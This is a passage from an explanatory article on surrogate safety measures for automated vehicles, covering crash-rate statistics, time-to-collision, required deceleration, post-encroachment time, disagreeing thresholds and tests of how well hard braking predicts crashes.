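# Single-number safety measures for automated vehicles: how they work, how they are gamed and what they miss

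## Why safety is measured without waiting for crashes

A surrogate safety measure is a quantity computed from ordinary traffic and used in place of crash counts, because crashes are too rare to count quickly. Typical examples are the seconds left before two cars would touch and the braking a driver would need to avoid a collision. Traffic engineers introduced such measures to find dangerous junctions before people were hurt there. Developers of automated vehicles now use them to judge whether a vehicle is fit for public roads and, inside the vehicle, to decide when it should brake.

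### How long a clean record has to be

In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. On its safety data pages, the robotaxi company Waymo converts these totals to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. The second rate is the fair comparison for a single vehicle, because it counts a two-car collision once for each car. The average human driver therefore has about 3 police-recorded crashes per million miles.

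If a test vehicle has a probability F of crashing on each mile, independently of the others, its chance of driving n miles without a crash is (1 − F)ⁿ. After n miles without a crash, a tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out every value of F for which that chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F). Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and, for small F, ln(1 − F) ≈ −F, this simplifies to n ≈ 3/F. Zero crashes in n miles therefore puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the crash rate per mile, a result known as the rule of three.

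To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles crash no more often than humans, who crash about 3 times per million miles, a fleet would have to drive one million miles without a crash. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would cover that in 17 days. Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so the same test takes far more miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same formula to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and arrived at 275 million miles without a death. The same 100 cars would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

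The benchmark has hardly changed since. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a press release from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. That rate would lengthen the test to about 303 million miles, because a machine must drive farther to show that it matches safer human drivers.

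All of this assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 cars 400 years.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for safe distances, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Lemma 1 of the paper shows how testing can miss a failure. If a failure has probability p per trial, where p is below 0.1, the chance of observing none in 1/p independent trials is at least e⁻², or about 13.5%. So a system that causes an accident once in a million hours, on average, may well complete a million hours without one, and those hours alone could not distinguish it from a system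 that never causes accidents. The bound is loose. For small p the true chance is close to e⁻¹, or 37%, and it takes 3/p trials to bring it down to 5%, which is the rule of three again.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that it would take at least 30 million miles to show that a vehicle matches human drivers on fatal accidents, roughly a ninth of the RAND figure. They assume one fatal accident per million hours at 30 miles per hour, which is about three times the official death rate per mile. They also count 1/p trials, where p is the probability of a fatal accident in each trial, although 95% confidence requires 3/p. Together, these two choices explain the ninefold difference. By the same method, showing a thousandfold improvement on human drivers would take 30 billion miles. They add that changing one line of the planning software would mean starting the test again. That is a strict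 view, since most edits leave most behaviour unchanged, but the mileage alone doesn't show how much of the old record still applies.

### What crash counts can already show

For the more common kinds of crash, at least one company has now driven enough miles to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to police. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive gives the underlying rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

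These comparisons took a lot of work because human drivers leave about a third of injury crashes unreported, while companies that run automated vehicles had to report even trivial contacts. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 company reports, removed duplicates to reach 977 incidents, and excluded those that were not crashes, were not on public roads or happened under manual control. They read the narrative for each of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. They say the method will be unsustainable as fleets grow.

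The same study shows that a record with no deaths proves little. The company reports for July 2021 to December 2024 contained no fatal crashes. In 2024, the busiest of those years, Waymo drove about 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. By the rule of three, zero deaths over that distance is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.6 per 100 million miles, about seven times the human average. Crash evidence also arrives only after the vehicles are on public roads, too late to inform the decision to release them.

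Simulation can help because a computer can run billions of virtual miles in a short time, but those miles cannot simply replace real ones in the arithmetic above. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that someone must first show that the simulator is realistic, and that any such demonstration applies only to the driving system used in it. Suppose a simulator predicts one system's accident rate to within one in a billion. A new version of the system then performs an odd manoeuvre once in a hundred million cases, which confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. If the simulator does not model that confusion, it will miss these crashes.

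### The traffic conflict and the safety pyramid

Researchers can instead count traffic conflicts, which are more frequent than crashes. A traffic conflict is an encounter in which road users would collide if neither changed speed or direction. Most end harmlessly because somebody brakes or swerves. In 1967, Perkins and Harris of General Motors published a method for counting conflicts at intersections, and for decades afterwards trained observers counted them by eye. As Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2023) point out in *How Good Are Deep Learning Methods for Automated Road Safety Analysis*, an observer or a camera can also record a conflict from start to finish, whereas crash reports contain little about how the people involved behaved beforehand.

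The standard illustration of this idea is the safety pyramid, which the Swedish traffic researcher Christer Hydén introduced in 1987. It arranges all encounters in traffic by severity. Fatal crashes are at the tip, followed by injury crashes, damage-only crashes, serious conflicts, slight conflicts and potential conflicts. The base consists of undisturbed passages, in which road users pass one another without difficulty. Each layer is much larger than the one above it. If the proportions between layers are stable, counting conflicts near the middle for a week gives an estimate of the number of crashes that would take years to observe.

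The pyramid supports inference from conflicts to crashes only where mild and severe events share causes, so that whatever makes one more frequent also makes the other more frequent. There are good reasons to expect this in many settings. Poor sight lines at a junction, for instance, should produce both hard braking and collisions. But the proportion of severe events varies by type. In the sample that Teoh and colleagues coded, 83% of head-on crashes and 72% of right-angle crashes were serious enough, or possibly serious enough, to report to police, compared with 11% of sideswipes between vehicles going the same way and 7% of reversing crashes. A count that mixes these types is a poor guide to the number of severe crashes unless the mix stays constant.

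The share of injury crashes that are serious may also vary with the driver. Waymo's published figures imply that human drivers have about one serious-injury crash for every 18 injury crashes, while Waymo's cars have about one for every 60. Waymo's ratio is based on about three serious crashes, so it could change considerably. Still, applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones.

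Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues criticise a popular statistic in road testing, the disengagement, in which a human safety driver takes over because the automated vehicle was about to cause an accident. They expect near misses to stop predicting accidents in the difficult, rare cases. For example, a vehicle whose software does not recognise some unusual object may drive at full speed into the first one it meets, with no earlier near misses to give warning. Researchers have used road sites and instrumented cars to test how well near misses predict crashes.

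### From a traffic scene to one number

Computers have largely replaced roadside observers, and the calculation now has five steps, each of which loses some information. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran an experiment using KITTI, a public dataset of video filmed from a moving car. Annotators had marked the positions of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in the video, and the experiment compared those positions with the output of three automatic trackers.

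Sensed positions come from software that detects each road user in each frame and links the detections into tracks. When a tracker joins two different cars into a single track, it creates a path that nobody drove and dangerous encounters that never took place. Small errors from frame to frame also make parked cars appear to move. The researchers split tracks at long gaps and froze any road user that had shifted by less than two metres, but all three trackers still found too many encounters and made them look too close, so traffic appeared less safe than it was. Traffic can also appear safer than it was, because a pedestrian whom the software never detects contributes nothing to the measure.

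Whether two road users are on a collision course depends on where they would go next, which no sensor can record. The simplest assumption, and the one used in this experiment, is that everyone continues in a straight line at constant speed. This ignores what the driver intends, so on a bend it projects an ordinary car into the oncoming lane. It can also miss a real conflict between two cars whose paths curve towards each other.

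The experiment used a continuous measure, time-to-collision (TTC), which is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present motion. A common alternative is post-encroachment time (PET), the number of seconds between one road user leaving a shared patch of road and the next one entering it. Liu and colleagues recalculated TTC for every frame, ignored values above ten seconds, and noted that analysts commonly keep only the lowest value in each encounter. A lowest value of two seconds then counts the same whether it comes from two cars creeping through a car park or from a lorry and a cyclist on a fast road. It also doesn't show how long the danger lasted.

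To count conflicts, the analyst has to choose a threshold below which an encounter qualifies. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, an encounter at 1.4 seconds counts and one at 1.6 does not, although the difference may be smaller than the tracking error. An encounter at 0.2 seconds counts the same as the one at 1.4.

Finally, the analyst adds up the conflicts and divides by miles, hours or passing vehicles. The denominator matters because a developer can lower the rate per mile by driving on empty roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues find the same weakness in mileage and disengagement statistics. Averaging over a whole journey can also hide one nearly fatal moment in an hour of calm driving.

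### Three uses, and the parts of the vehicle

How much these losses matter depends on what the number is used for. The oldest use is ranking road sites so that a city knows which junction to rebuild first. Only the order matters for this, so a tracker that makes every encounter look half a second too close does little harm if the error is the same at every junction.

Assessing a vehicle is harder than assessing a junction. The tester wants to know whether the ego vehicle, the one being assessed, is safe enough in absolute terms or safer than a human driver. A constant bias no longer cancels out if the figures for the ego vehicle come from its own sensors and those for human drivers come from roadside cameras. Unlike a junction, a vehicle also has developers who can adjust it to improve its score on the measure.

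The remaining use is to trigger action while driving, as when an emergency braking system applies the brakes once TTC drops below a set value. Such a system has to judge each encounter correctly within a fraction of a second, before the outcome is known. It therefore can't use observed PET, which can't be calculated until the second road user has reached the shared patch or hit the first. False alarms are also dangerous here, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind.

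A measure that triggers braking becomes part of the automated vehicle's driving system, which engineers usually divide into four parts. Perception turns the raw output of cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go. Planning, done by software called the planner, chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. Control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead divide the system into sensing, planning and acting, and regard acting as largely solved.

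A dangerously short time to collision (TTC) can originate in several parts of the driving system. The cameras may have detected a cyclist late, the forecast may have been wrong, the planner may have accepted too small a gap, or the brakes may have responded slowly. Each fault can produce the same TTC but needs a different repair. The parts also need different tests. A developer can check perception largely against recordings, because a recorded pedestrian's movements don't depend on how the software interprets them. The developer can't test planning this way, because other drivers respond to what the automated vehicle does, and a recording made with one planner doesn't show how they would have behaved around another.

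## Time-to-collision, required braking and post-encroachment time

### Time-to-collision

When one car follows another, time-to-collision (TTC) is d/Δv, where d is the gap between them and Δv is how much faster the follower is moving than the leader. A follower that is no faster than its leader never closes the gap, so its TTC is infinite. The measure goes back to a 1972 paper by Hayward, who wanted a "scale of danger" to tell near misses from routine encounters.

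This formula covers only movement along a single line. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022), a review of 43 measures, gives the general definition. TTC is the time until the predicted distance between two road users first reaches zero, or infinity if it never does. The analyst chooses the rule for predicting their positions, called a motion model, and the simplest one assumes constant speed in a straight line. Two analysts with different motion models can therefore get different TTCs for the same scene without either making a mistake.

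The simple version of TTC works best in car following, because both cars move along the same line. Westhofen and colleagues use automatic emergency braking on motorways as their example of a good fit. Engineers who design adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, often use the inverse, 1/TTC. It rises with the danger and falls smoothly to zero as the two speeds become equal, whereas TTC goes to infinity. In *Comparative assessment of safety indicators for vehicle trajectories on the highway*, Mullakkal-Babu, Wang and colleagues (2017) treat an inverse above 0.5 per second as unsafe, which corresponds to a TTC below two seconds.

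### Required deceleration

A time-to-collision (TTC) of 2 seconds can be plenty of time or far too little. A car in a slow queue has a TTC of 2 seconds if it is 4 m behind the next car and closing at 2 m/s. So does a car on a main road that is 40 m behind a tractor and closing at 20 m/s.

Required deceleration distinguishes the two cases. It is the constant braking rate at which the follower would just avoid touching the leader if the leader kept its speed. A follower braking at a rate a needs Δv/a seconds to lose its extra speed. During that time it approaches the leader at an average of Δv/2, so it uses up Δv²/(2a) of the gap. Setting this equal to the full gap d gives a = Δv²/(2d). The car in the queue needs 0.5 m/s² and the car behind the tractor needs 5 m/s². The formula also equals Δv/(2 × TTC), so at equal TTC the required braking is proportional to the closing speed.

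*Criticality Metrics* (Westhofen, 2026), the online catalogue that accompanies the review, reproduces a scale for these values that Hupfer published in 1997. Below 1 m/s², the driver is only adapting to traffic. Values from 4 to 6 m/s² count as a heavy reaction, and higher values as emergency braking.

The driver behind the tractor also has less time to react. *Performance evaluation of surrogate measures of safety with naturalistic driving data* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2021) takes 6.8 m/s² as the hardest a car can brake. At that rate, the driver in the queue can wait 1.85 seconds before braking and still avoid contact, while the driver behind the tractor can wait only 0.53 seconds. This waiting time is itself a safety measure, called time-to-brake. When both vehicles hold their speed, it equals TTC minus Δv/(2a), where a is the hardest possible braking. A driver who needs one second to react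 to the tractor will hit it unless there is room to steer around it.

Published values of required deceleration, usually abbreviated to DRAC, are not always comparable. Lu and colleagues trace the measure to a 1976 paper by Cooper and Ferguson. They print the formula without the 2 in the denominator, which doubles every value. The car-following formula in the review by Westhofen and colleagues adds Δv²/(2d) to the leader's acceleration instead of subtracting it. As printed, it returns zero whenever the leader holds its speed, however fast the follower is closing in.

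### Close following at equal speeds

In a third case, both measures miss the danger. Two cars travel 5 m apart at 30 m/s (108 km/h). Because their speeds are equal, TTC is infinite and required deceleration is zero. The leader then brakes at 6 m/s², and the follower does the same one second later. In that second the leader covers 27 m and the follower 30 m, so the gap shrinks to 2 m. The leader is now 6 m/s slower, and the difference stays the same because both cars are braking equally hard. They collide a third of a second after the follower starts braking.

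TTC becomes finite once the leader brakes, but too late to help. It falls below 1.5 seconds, a common threshold, about 0.48 seconds after the leader begins to brake. The crash is then 0.85 seconds away, so a driver who waited for a warning at that threshold and needed one second to react would crash before braking.

Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues make the same point with a car following 1 m behind its leader. This counts as safe under TTC as long as the speeds match, because TTC is calculated as if both cars will hold their speed. The danger in following so closely is that one of them might change speed.

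Lu and colleagues found such an event in real data. They took 85 rear-end conflicts from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, an American project that recorded people's everyday driving, and classed 28 as severe and 57 as milder by how hard the drivers had braked. For each of six measures, they then looked for the threshold that would catch all 28 severe conflicts. The threshold for TTC was 4.5 seconds, well above the usual 1.5 to 3. For required deceleration, it was 0.35 m/s², or 0.175 m/s² with the missing factor of 2 restored, which is far down in the lowest class of Hupfer's scale. They attribute the low deceleration threshold to a single event, in which two cars were driving fast and close together at almost the same speed.

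These loose thresholds caused many false alarms. Only about 35% of flagged events were severe, which means the measures also flagged roughly 50 of the 57 milder events. The sample is small, and one unusual event determined some of the thresholds, so these results don't justify adopting 4.5 seconds as a general standard. But that event was an ordinary rear-end conflict, the type engineers consider best suited to TTC.

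Other measures allow for the chance that the leader will brake. One of them, the potential index for collision with urgent deceleration (PICUD), is the gap that would remain if both cars braked hard to a standstill, with the follower starting after a reaction time t. It equals d + (v₁² − v₂²)/(2a) − v₂t, where d is the current gap, v₁ is the leader's speed, v₂ is the follower's speed and a is the deceleration of both cars. A negative result means a collision. For the two cars at 30 m/s and a reaction time of one second, the result is 5 + 0 − 30 = −25 m, so they would have needed a gap of 30 m.

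Time headway is a simpler measure. It is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current position, which is 5/30 or 0.17 seconds here. According to Westhofen, Germany recommends 1.8 seconds and fines drivers below 0.9, Sweden fines drivers below 1 second, and Austria fines drivers below 0.4. All three countries would fine the driver in this example, even though the TTC is infinite.

### Acceleration, duration and sideways movement

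Researchers have fixed several of these weaknesses one at a time. In 2008 Ozbay and others published modified TTC, which assumes that both vehicles keep their current acceleration instead of their current speed. In the third case modified TTC, like TTC, is infinite until the leader starts to brake, because there is no deceleration to include. It then drops to 1.29 seconds, close to the 1.33 seconds that actually remain. Modified TTC also requires estimates of acceleration, which are noisy. Lu and colleagues give this noise as a practical reason for leaving acceleration out.

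Minderhoud and Bovy addressed duration in 2001 with two measures that summarise a whole encounter. Time-exposed TTC is the number of seconds during which TTC is below a chosen threshold. Time-integrated TTC also accounts for how far below the threshold TTC is, by adding up the difference over that time. Suppose the threshold is 3 seconds and TTC stays at 2.9 seconds for four seconds. Time-exposed TTC is then 4 seconds, and time-integrated TTC is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 seconds squared. If TTC had stayed at 1 second instead, the exposed time would be the same but the integrated value would be 8. Seconds squared are hard to interpret, and Westhofen found no published threshold for either measure. Both measures also have the same gaps as TTC, so an hour of driving 5 m behind a leader at equal speed adds nothing to either.

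Sideways movement is harder to include. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues simulated a car that cuts in from the next lane, starting two seconds into the run. For the car behind, TTC had no value until the other car crossed the lane boundary. Then, about 4.6 seconds into the run, it jumped straight to its most dangerous level. Part of the delay came from the simulation's rule that a vehicle counted as the leader only once it was in the same lane, but any one-dimensional TTC needs some rule for identifying the leader.

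Two-dimensional TTC does not use that rule. A version that Guo and others published in 2023 first calculates when the lengthwise gap will close and checks whether the two vehicles will overlap sideways at that moment. It then calculates when the sideways gap will close and checks for lengthwise overlap. The TTC is the smaller of the valid times. This version assumes that both vehicles point in the same direction, which is reasonable for a gentle lane change on a motorway but not for a roundabout.

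*Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2025) removed that assumption and extended the method to lorries with trailers, whose two parts can point in different directions. In tests on 30 simulated scenarios in which a lorry cut in front of a car, the new version correctly predicted 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, compared with 7 for the older one.

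The extra dimension matters for ordinary cars too. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by other researchers in which one-dimensional TTC differed from the fuller calculation by about 20%, even for values below 1.5 seconds. At 1.5 seconds, that is a difference of about 0.3 seconds, enough to move many encounters across the threshold.

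A more cautious variant, worst time-to-collision, is the shortest time in which two road users could collide, given every movement they could physically make. Westhofen rates its sensitivity, the share of dangerous scenes it flags, as almost perfect. Its specificity, the share of harmless scenes it correctly leaves unflagged, is low because nearly any two cars in adjacent lanes could collide if both drivers swerved. It is useful for a first pass through a large set of recordings when a person or a second measure will check the scenes it flags.

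### Post-encroachment time

At a junction, TTC is often infinite even when road users come very close to each other. It is finite only if the motion model predicts that both will be in the same place at the same instant. Westhofen and colleagues point out that this rarely happens when two paths cross, especially if the model treats vehicles as points. Post-encroachment time (PET), which Allen, Shin and Cooper introduced in 1978, is the time between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the next one entering it. PET suits crossing paths better because it has a value even if the two were never on a collision course.

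Suppose a car clears a crosswalk 0.8 seconds before a pedestrian steps into the part it has just driven over. PET is 0.8 seconds. If both move steadily, TTC is infinite throughout the approach because they are never on a collision course.

PET is calculated from two observed times, so it needs no motion model, but the analyst must choose a boundary for the shared patch. If the car drives at 10 m/s and the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, moving the boundary outwards by 1 m on every side makes the car leave 0.1 seconds later and the pedestrian enter 0.7 seconds earlier. This reduces the PET of the same encounter by 0.8 seconds, to about zero. Westhofen warns that a PET of zero need not mean a crash, depending on how the analyst draws the patch.

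The formula for post-encroachment time (PET) does not include the car's speed, so a PET of 0.8 seconds counts the same whether the car is moving at walking pace or at 80 km/h. PET also doesn't depend on who goes first, although the order can make a great difference to the pedestrian. A pedestrian who arrives after the car can avoid it by waiting a moment longer. If the pedestrian crosses first and the car arrives 0.8 seconds later, a stumble could be fatal.

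The more serious problem is that some near misses have no PET. If a pedestrian about to step off the kerb notices the car at the last moment and jumps back, they never enter the patch. There is then no arrival time from which to subtract the car's departure time, so a list of encounters sorted by PET will omit this one. Westhofen describes two related gaps. PET is undefined if both road users are inside the patch at the same time, as happens when they collide there, and it can be undefined if one of them stops inside it.

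Successful emergency braking can produce a reassuringly high PET. Suppose a driver stops 1 m short of a pedestrian on the crosswalk, then drives on four seconds after the pedestrian has left the car's path. PET is 4 seconds, and under one standard in the catalogue, anything above 2 seconds is normal interaction. Westhofen therefore rates the sensitivity of PET as only medium. Its specificity is high, because two road users seldom pass through the same patch of road within a second of each other when nothing is wrong.

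### What exists during an encounter and what only afterwards

Salah and colleagues sort the measures by when their values become known. TTC, modified TTC and two-dimensional TTC are predictive because a computer can calculate them during the encounter from current positions and movements, and a vehicle can brake in response. Required deceleration belongs with them for the same reason.

An emergency braking system cannot use observed PET, because it is known only afterwards. Suppose that a pedestrian crosses first and a car follows. PET becomes known when the car's front bumper enters the patch of road where their paths cross. By then, either the pedestrian has left and there is nothing to warn about, or the pedestrian is still there and it is too late to warn. Faster computers or better sensors would not change this, because PET cannot be measured until the event that the warning is meant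 to prevent has happened.

Observed PET can still inform later decisions. Salah and colleagues suggest that a traffic-light controller could count the low PET values in one signal cycle and change the timing of the next, for example by giving pedestrians a head start. Time-exposed and time-integrated TTC are calculated from predictions, but they also describe the past because both are totals over a completed stretch of driving.

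In predictive versions of PET, the analyst predicts when each road user will reach the point where their paths cross and takes the difference between the two times. In the crosswalk example, this difference would be about 0.8 seconds throughout the approach, and it would also have a value for the pedestrian who jumped back, up to the moment of the jump. Another version, initially attempted PET, combines the observed time at which a turning vehicle clears the patch with the predicted arrival time of the vehicle that had right of way. It becomes available just before that second vehicle arrives.

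Predicted arrival times can make a distant encounter look critical. If a car is 10 seconds from a crossing and a pedestrian is 10.8 seconds away, the predicted difference is only 0.8 seconds, although either has ample time to slow down. One remedy, which Westhofen and colleagues describe, is to multiply the difference by the sum of the two arrival times. The result here is 0.8 × 20.8 = 16.6 seconds squared, which is above the published threshold of 3, so the encounter no longer counts as critical. If the two are 1 and 1.8 seconds away, the result is 0.8 × 2.8 = 2.2, which is below the threshold, so the encounter still counts as critical.

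Predictive measures can also change abruptly. If one vehicle changes its heading by a few degrees, the motion model may stop predicting a collision, and TTC jumps from a small number to infinity between frames, although the danger has barely changed. Observed PET can't jump this way because each encounter has only one value.

### Why the thresholds disagree

The thresholds in use vary widely, as the following selection shows.

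| Measure | Threshold | Purpose | Listed or used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 1, 1.5 or 3 s | sorting recorded encounters | Westhofen |
| TTC | 1.15 s | finding high-risk encounters at junctions without signals | Salah and colleagues |
| TTC | 4.5 s | catching all severe events in a sample of 85 | Lu and colleagues |
| PET | 0.45 s | judging lane changes and cut-ins on highways | Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues |
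| PET | 1 or 1.5 s | identifying critical encounters | Westhofen |
| PET | up to 6 s | finding conflicts at junctions | Salah and colleagues |
| Required deceleration | 3.4 m/s² | classifying test scenarios | Westhofen |
| Required deceleration | 5 m/s² | starting an emergency manoeuvre under a UN rule for automated lane keeping | Westhofen |
| Required deceleration | 6 m/s² | triggering automatic emergency braking | Westhofen |

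The highest PET threshold is thirteen times the lowest. Some of this spread comes from habit and small samples, but much of it has physical causes, as a calculation for TTC shows. A driver with reaction time t who can brake at a rate a and is closing on the car ahead at speed Δv needs a distance of Δv × t + Δv²/(2a) to avoid hitting it. Dividing by Δv gives t + Δv/(2a), the smallest TTC at which braking can still prevent a collision.

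Lu and colleagues used a reaction time of one second and braking of 6.8 m/s². With those values, a TTC of 1.5 seconds is just enough to avoid a crash at a closing speed of 6.8 m/s, or about 24 km/h, which is a reasonable figure for city traffic. A driver who approaches a stationary queue on a motorway at 30 m/s needs 3.2 seconds, so a threshold of 1.5 seconds would classify the driver as safe well after braking could no longer prevent the crash. On ice, where a car might manage only 2 m/s², the driver would need 8.5 seconds. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues argue more generally that a safe TTC depends on the road surface, the type of vehicle and the driver's reaction time, none of which are in the formula for TTC.

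Automated vehicles change the threshold again. If a computer begins to brake after 0.2 seconds, it needs a TTC of only 0.7 seconds at a closing speed of 24 km/h. The vehicle may be able to handle a low TTC that would be alarming with a human at the wheel, though the human driver behind it may not be.

The main difficulty with PET is that normal spacing differs between kinds of road. Cars on a motorway often pass the same point less than two seconds apart, and Germany's recommended headway is 1.8 seconds. Applying the 6-second threshold from junctions to motorway lane changes would therefore count almost every lane change in busy traffic as a conflict. The 0.45-second threshold avoids this, but at a crosswalk it would exclude the pedestrian who stepped out 0.8 seconds behind the car.

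These thresholds fit cyclists and pedestrians less well than they fit cars. A pedestrian can stop or turn around within a step, so a prediction based on constant speed goes out of date quickly. Westhofen and colleagues add that a cyclist's braking is hard to model and that cyclists often steer and brake at once, which makes any measure based on the time left to brake unreliable for them. The catalogue rates TTC as better suited to motor vehicles than to pedestrians or cyclists, and neither its TTC entry nor its PET entry gives a separate threshold for cyclists. Analysts who apply car thresholds to cyclists are therefore assuming that a margin adequate between two cars is also adequate between a car and an unprotected cyclist.

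The right threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Someone searching a million recorded encounters for interesting ones can accept many false alarms, so a high TTC threshold is appropriate. An emergency braking system needs a much lower one because its false alarms are dangerous. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of a study that used a time-to-brake threshold of 0.4 seconds to decide whether braking could still prevent a collision. They note that the same value would miss too many dangerous scenes in a search through recordings.

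### Matching measures to encounters

People who work with these measures can fairly reply to the cases above that nobody designed TTC for crosswalks or PET for queues of cars, and that a measure can be sound for one type of encounter and useless for another. Two reviews support them. In one, Salah and colleagues drew on 56 sources and concluded that no single measure is valid everywhere. They recommend one-dimensional TTC for rear-end conflicts on straight roads, modified TTC for stop-and-start traffic, and two-dimensional TTC for crossing, turning and lane changes. They also recommend PET for crossings and encounters with pedestrians, provided that nobody needs a warning. They did not formally assess the quality of their sources, so their recommendations are informed advice rather than test results.

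Westhofen and colleagues developed a procedure for matching measures to tasks. The user lists a task's requirements, ranks them by importance and works down the list, eliminating every measure that fails one. The researchers demonstrated the procedure on an unprotected left turn, in which a car turns across the path of an oncoming car. The task was to find the most dangerous versions of this manoeuvre in simulation, for use in later safety tests of an automated vehicle.

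They started with all 43 measures and first removed those for pedestrians, then those for car following, such as time headway. Next they removed TTC, time-exposed TTC, time-integrated TTC, time-to-brake and other measures that need a predicted collision, because a simple motion model seldom predicts one in a left turn for long enough to give a useful series of values. They also removed measures that give only a yes-or-no result, which leaves an optimiser no gradient to follow, and measures that ignore the second car. Fourteen measures remained, including PET, its predictive version and required deceleration.

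The review's decision to keep required deceleration while removing TTC is questionable. It defines required deceleration as the mildest braking that avoids a predicted collision. If the motion model predicts no collision, no braking is needed and the value is zero, in exactly the scenes where TTC is infinite. The reason for removing TTC therefore applies to required deceleration too, unless the user pairs it with a better motion model.

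Users need to choose a measure by the danger they want to detect as well as by the type of encounter. The two cars 5 m apart at 30 m/s are in a car-following encounter on a straight road, where both reviews recommend TTC, but their TTC is infinite until the leader brakes. TTC and required deceleration detect a collision that is already approaching. Time headway or PICUD is the better choice for detecting a gap too small to avoid a collision if the leader brakes.

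The ratings behind the left-turn example come largely from expert judgement. Westhofen and colleagues call them hypotheses and cite published evidence where they could find it, but they found none for many of the 43 measures.

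## How well near misses predict crashes

### Two tests of validity

A measure can suit an encounter well and still predict crashes poorly. Anyone who uses near misses in place of crash counts needs evidence that the measure is valid, meaning that changes in it reflect changes in safety.

In research on near-crashes and driver distraction, Guo and others proposed two tests of whether near misses are a valid substitute for crashes. The two should have similar causes, and their frequencies should be strongly correlated. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, note that researchers have relied mainly on correlation. To compare causes, experts have to investigate individual crashes, whereas calculating a correlation requires only counts of near misses and crashes.

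A measure that correlates with crashes can still be misleading about the effect of a particular change. If a city resurfaces a slippery road, tyres grip better, so sensors may record more hard braking while crashes become rarer. Roads with more hard braking may still have more crashes across the city, but an engineer who judged the new surface by the braking count would wrongly conclude that it had made the road more dangerous.

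### Hard braking in California and Virginia

Li, Shahane and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, ran the frequency test using data from cars with Android Auto, Google's in-car software. They counted a hard-braking event whenever deceleration passed a set threshold, and compared the number of events per mile with ten years of police-reported crashes on 100,102 road segments in California and 65,518 in Virginia. In a single month, hard braking occurred on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes did.

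The model is a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more than chance alone would produce. The expected number of crashes on a segment is the traffic volume times the segment's length times the number of years, multiplied by exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …). One of the x terms is the logarithm of the hard-braking rate. The others account for road type, number of lanes, ramps and bends. If the logarithm is natural, the expected crash rate is proportional to the hard-braking rate raised to the power of its coefficient.

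That coefficient was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Both are positive and statistically significant, so hard braking passes the frequency test in both states, but the link is about ten times as strong in Virginia. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the standard errors are only 0.02 and 0.007. A segment with twice as much hard braking as an otherwise similar one has 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. With ten times as much hard braking, it has 70% more in Virginia and 5% more in California.

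The state averages show the same problem. On motorways and other roads with controlled access, California and Virginia both had 0.003 hard-braking events per mile, but California had 5.07 crashes per million miles and Virginia had 2.11. On highways without controlled access, California had ten times as much hard braking as Virginia, yet the crash rates were almost equal, at 6.20 and 6.44 per million miles. A braking rate therefore cannot be converted into a crash rate without local crash data. Li, Shahane and colleagues suggest that differences in traffic, road design and driving habits may explain the gap between the coefficients.

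Their case study is a short stretch of freeway in the San Francisco Bay Area, where traffic joining from one freeway crosses traffic leaving for another. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average hard-braking rate for California freeways. The braking rate would help an engineer find this place quickly, but under the California coefficient, 70 times the braking corresponds to only 9% more crashes. Ramps make a much larger difference in the model, where a segment with a ramp has about 3.5 times the crash rate of one without.

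The braking data cover one month, September 2025, and the crash data cover the previous decade. The comparison can therefore detect only causes that stay much the same for years, such as road layout. It also compares roads rather than vehicles, so it does not show whether vehicles that brake hard more often also crash more often. Judging a vehicle by its hard braking would require that evidence.

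### Extending the curve from near misses to crashes

Regression needs crash records, which do not exist for a planned junction or a new vehicle. Extreme value theory can be used to estimate crash rates from near misses alone. Engineers also use this branch of statistics to estimate floods higher than any on record.

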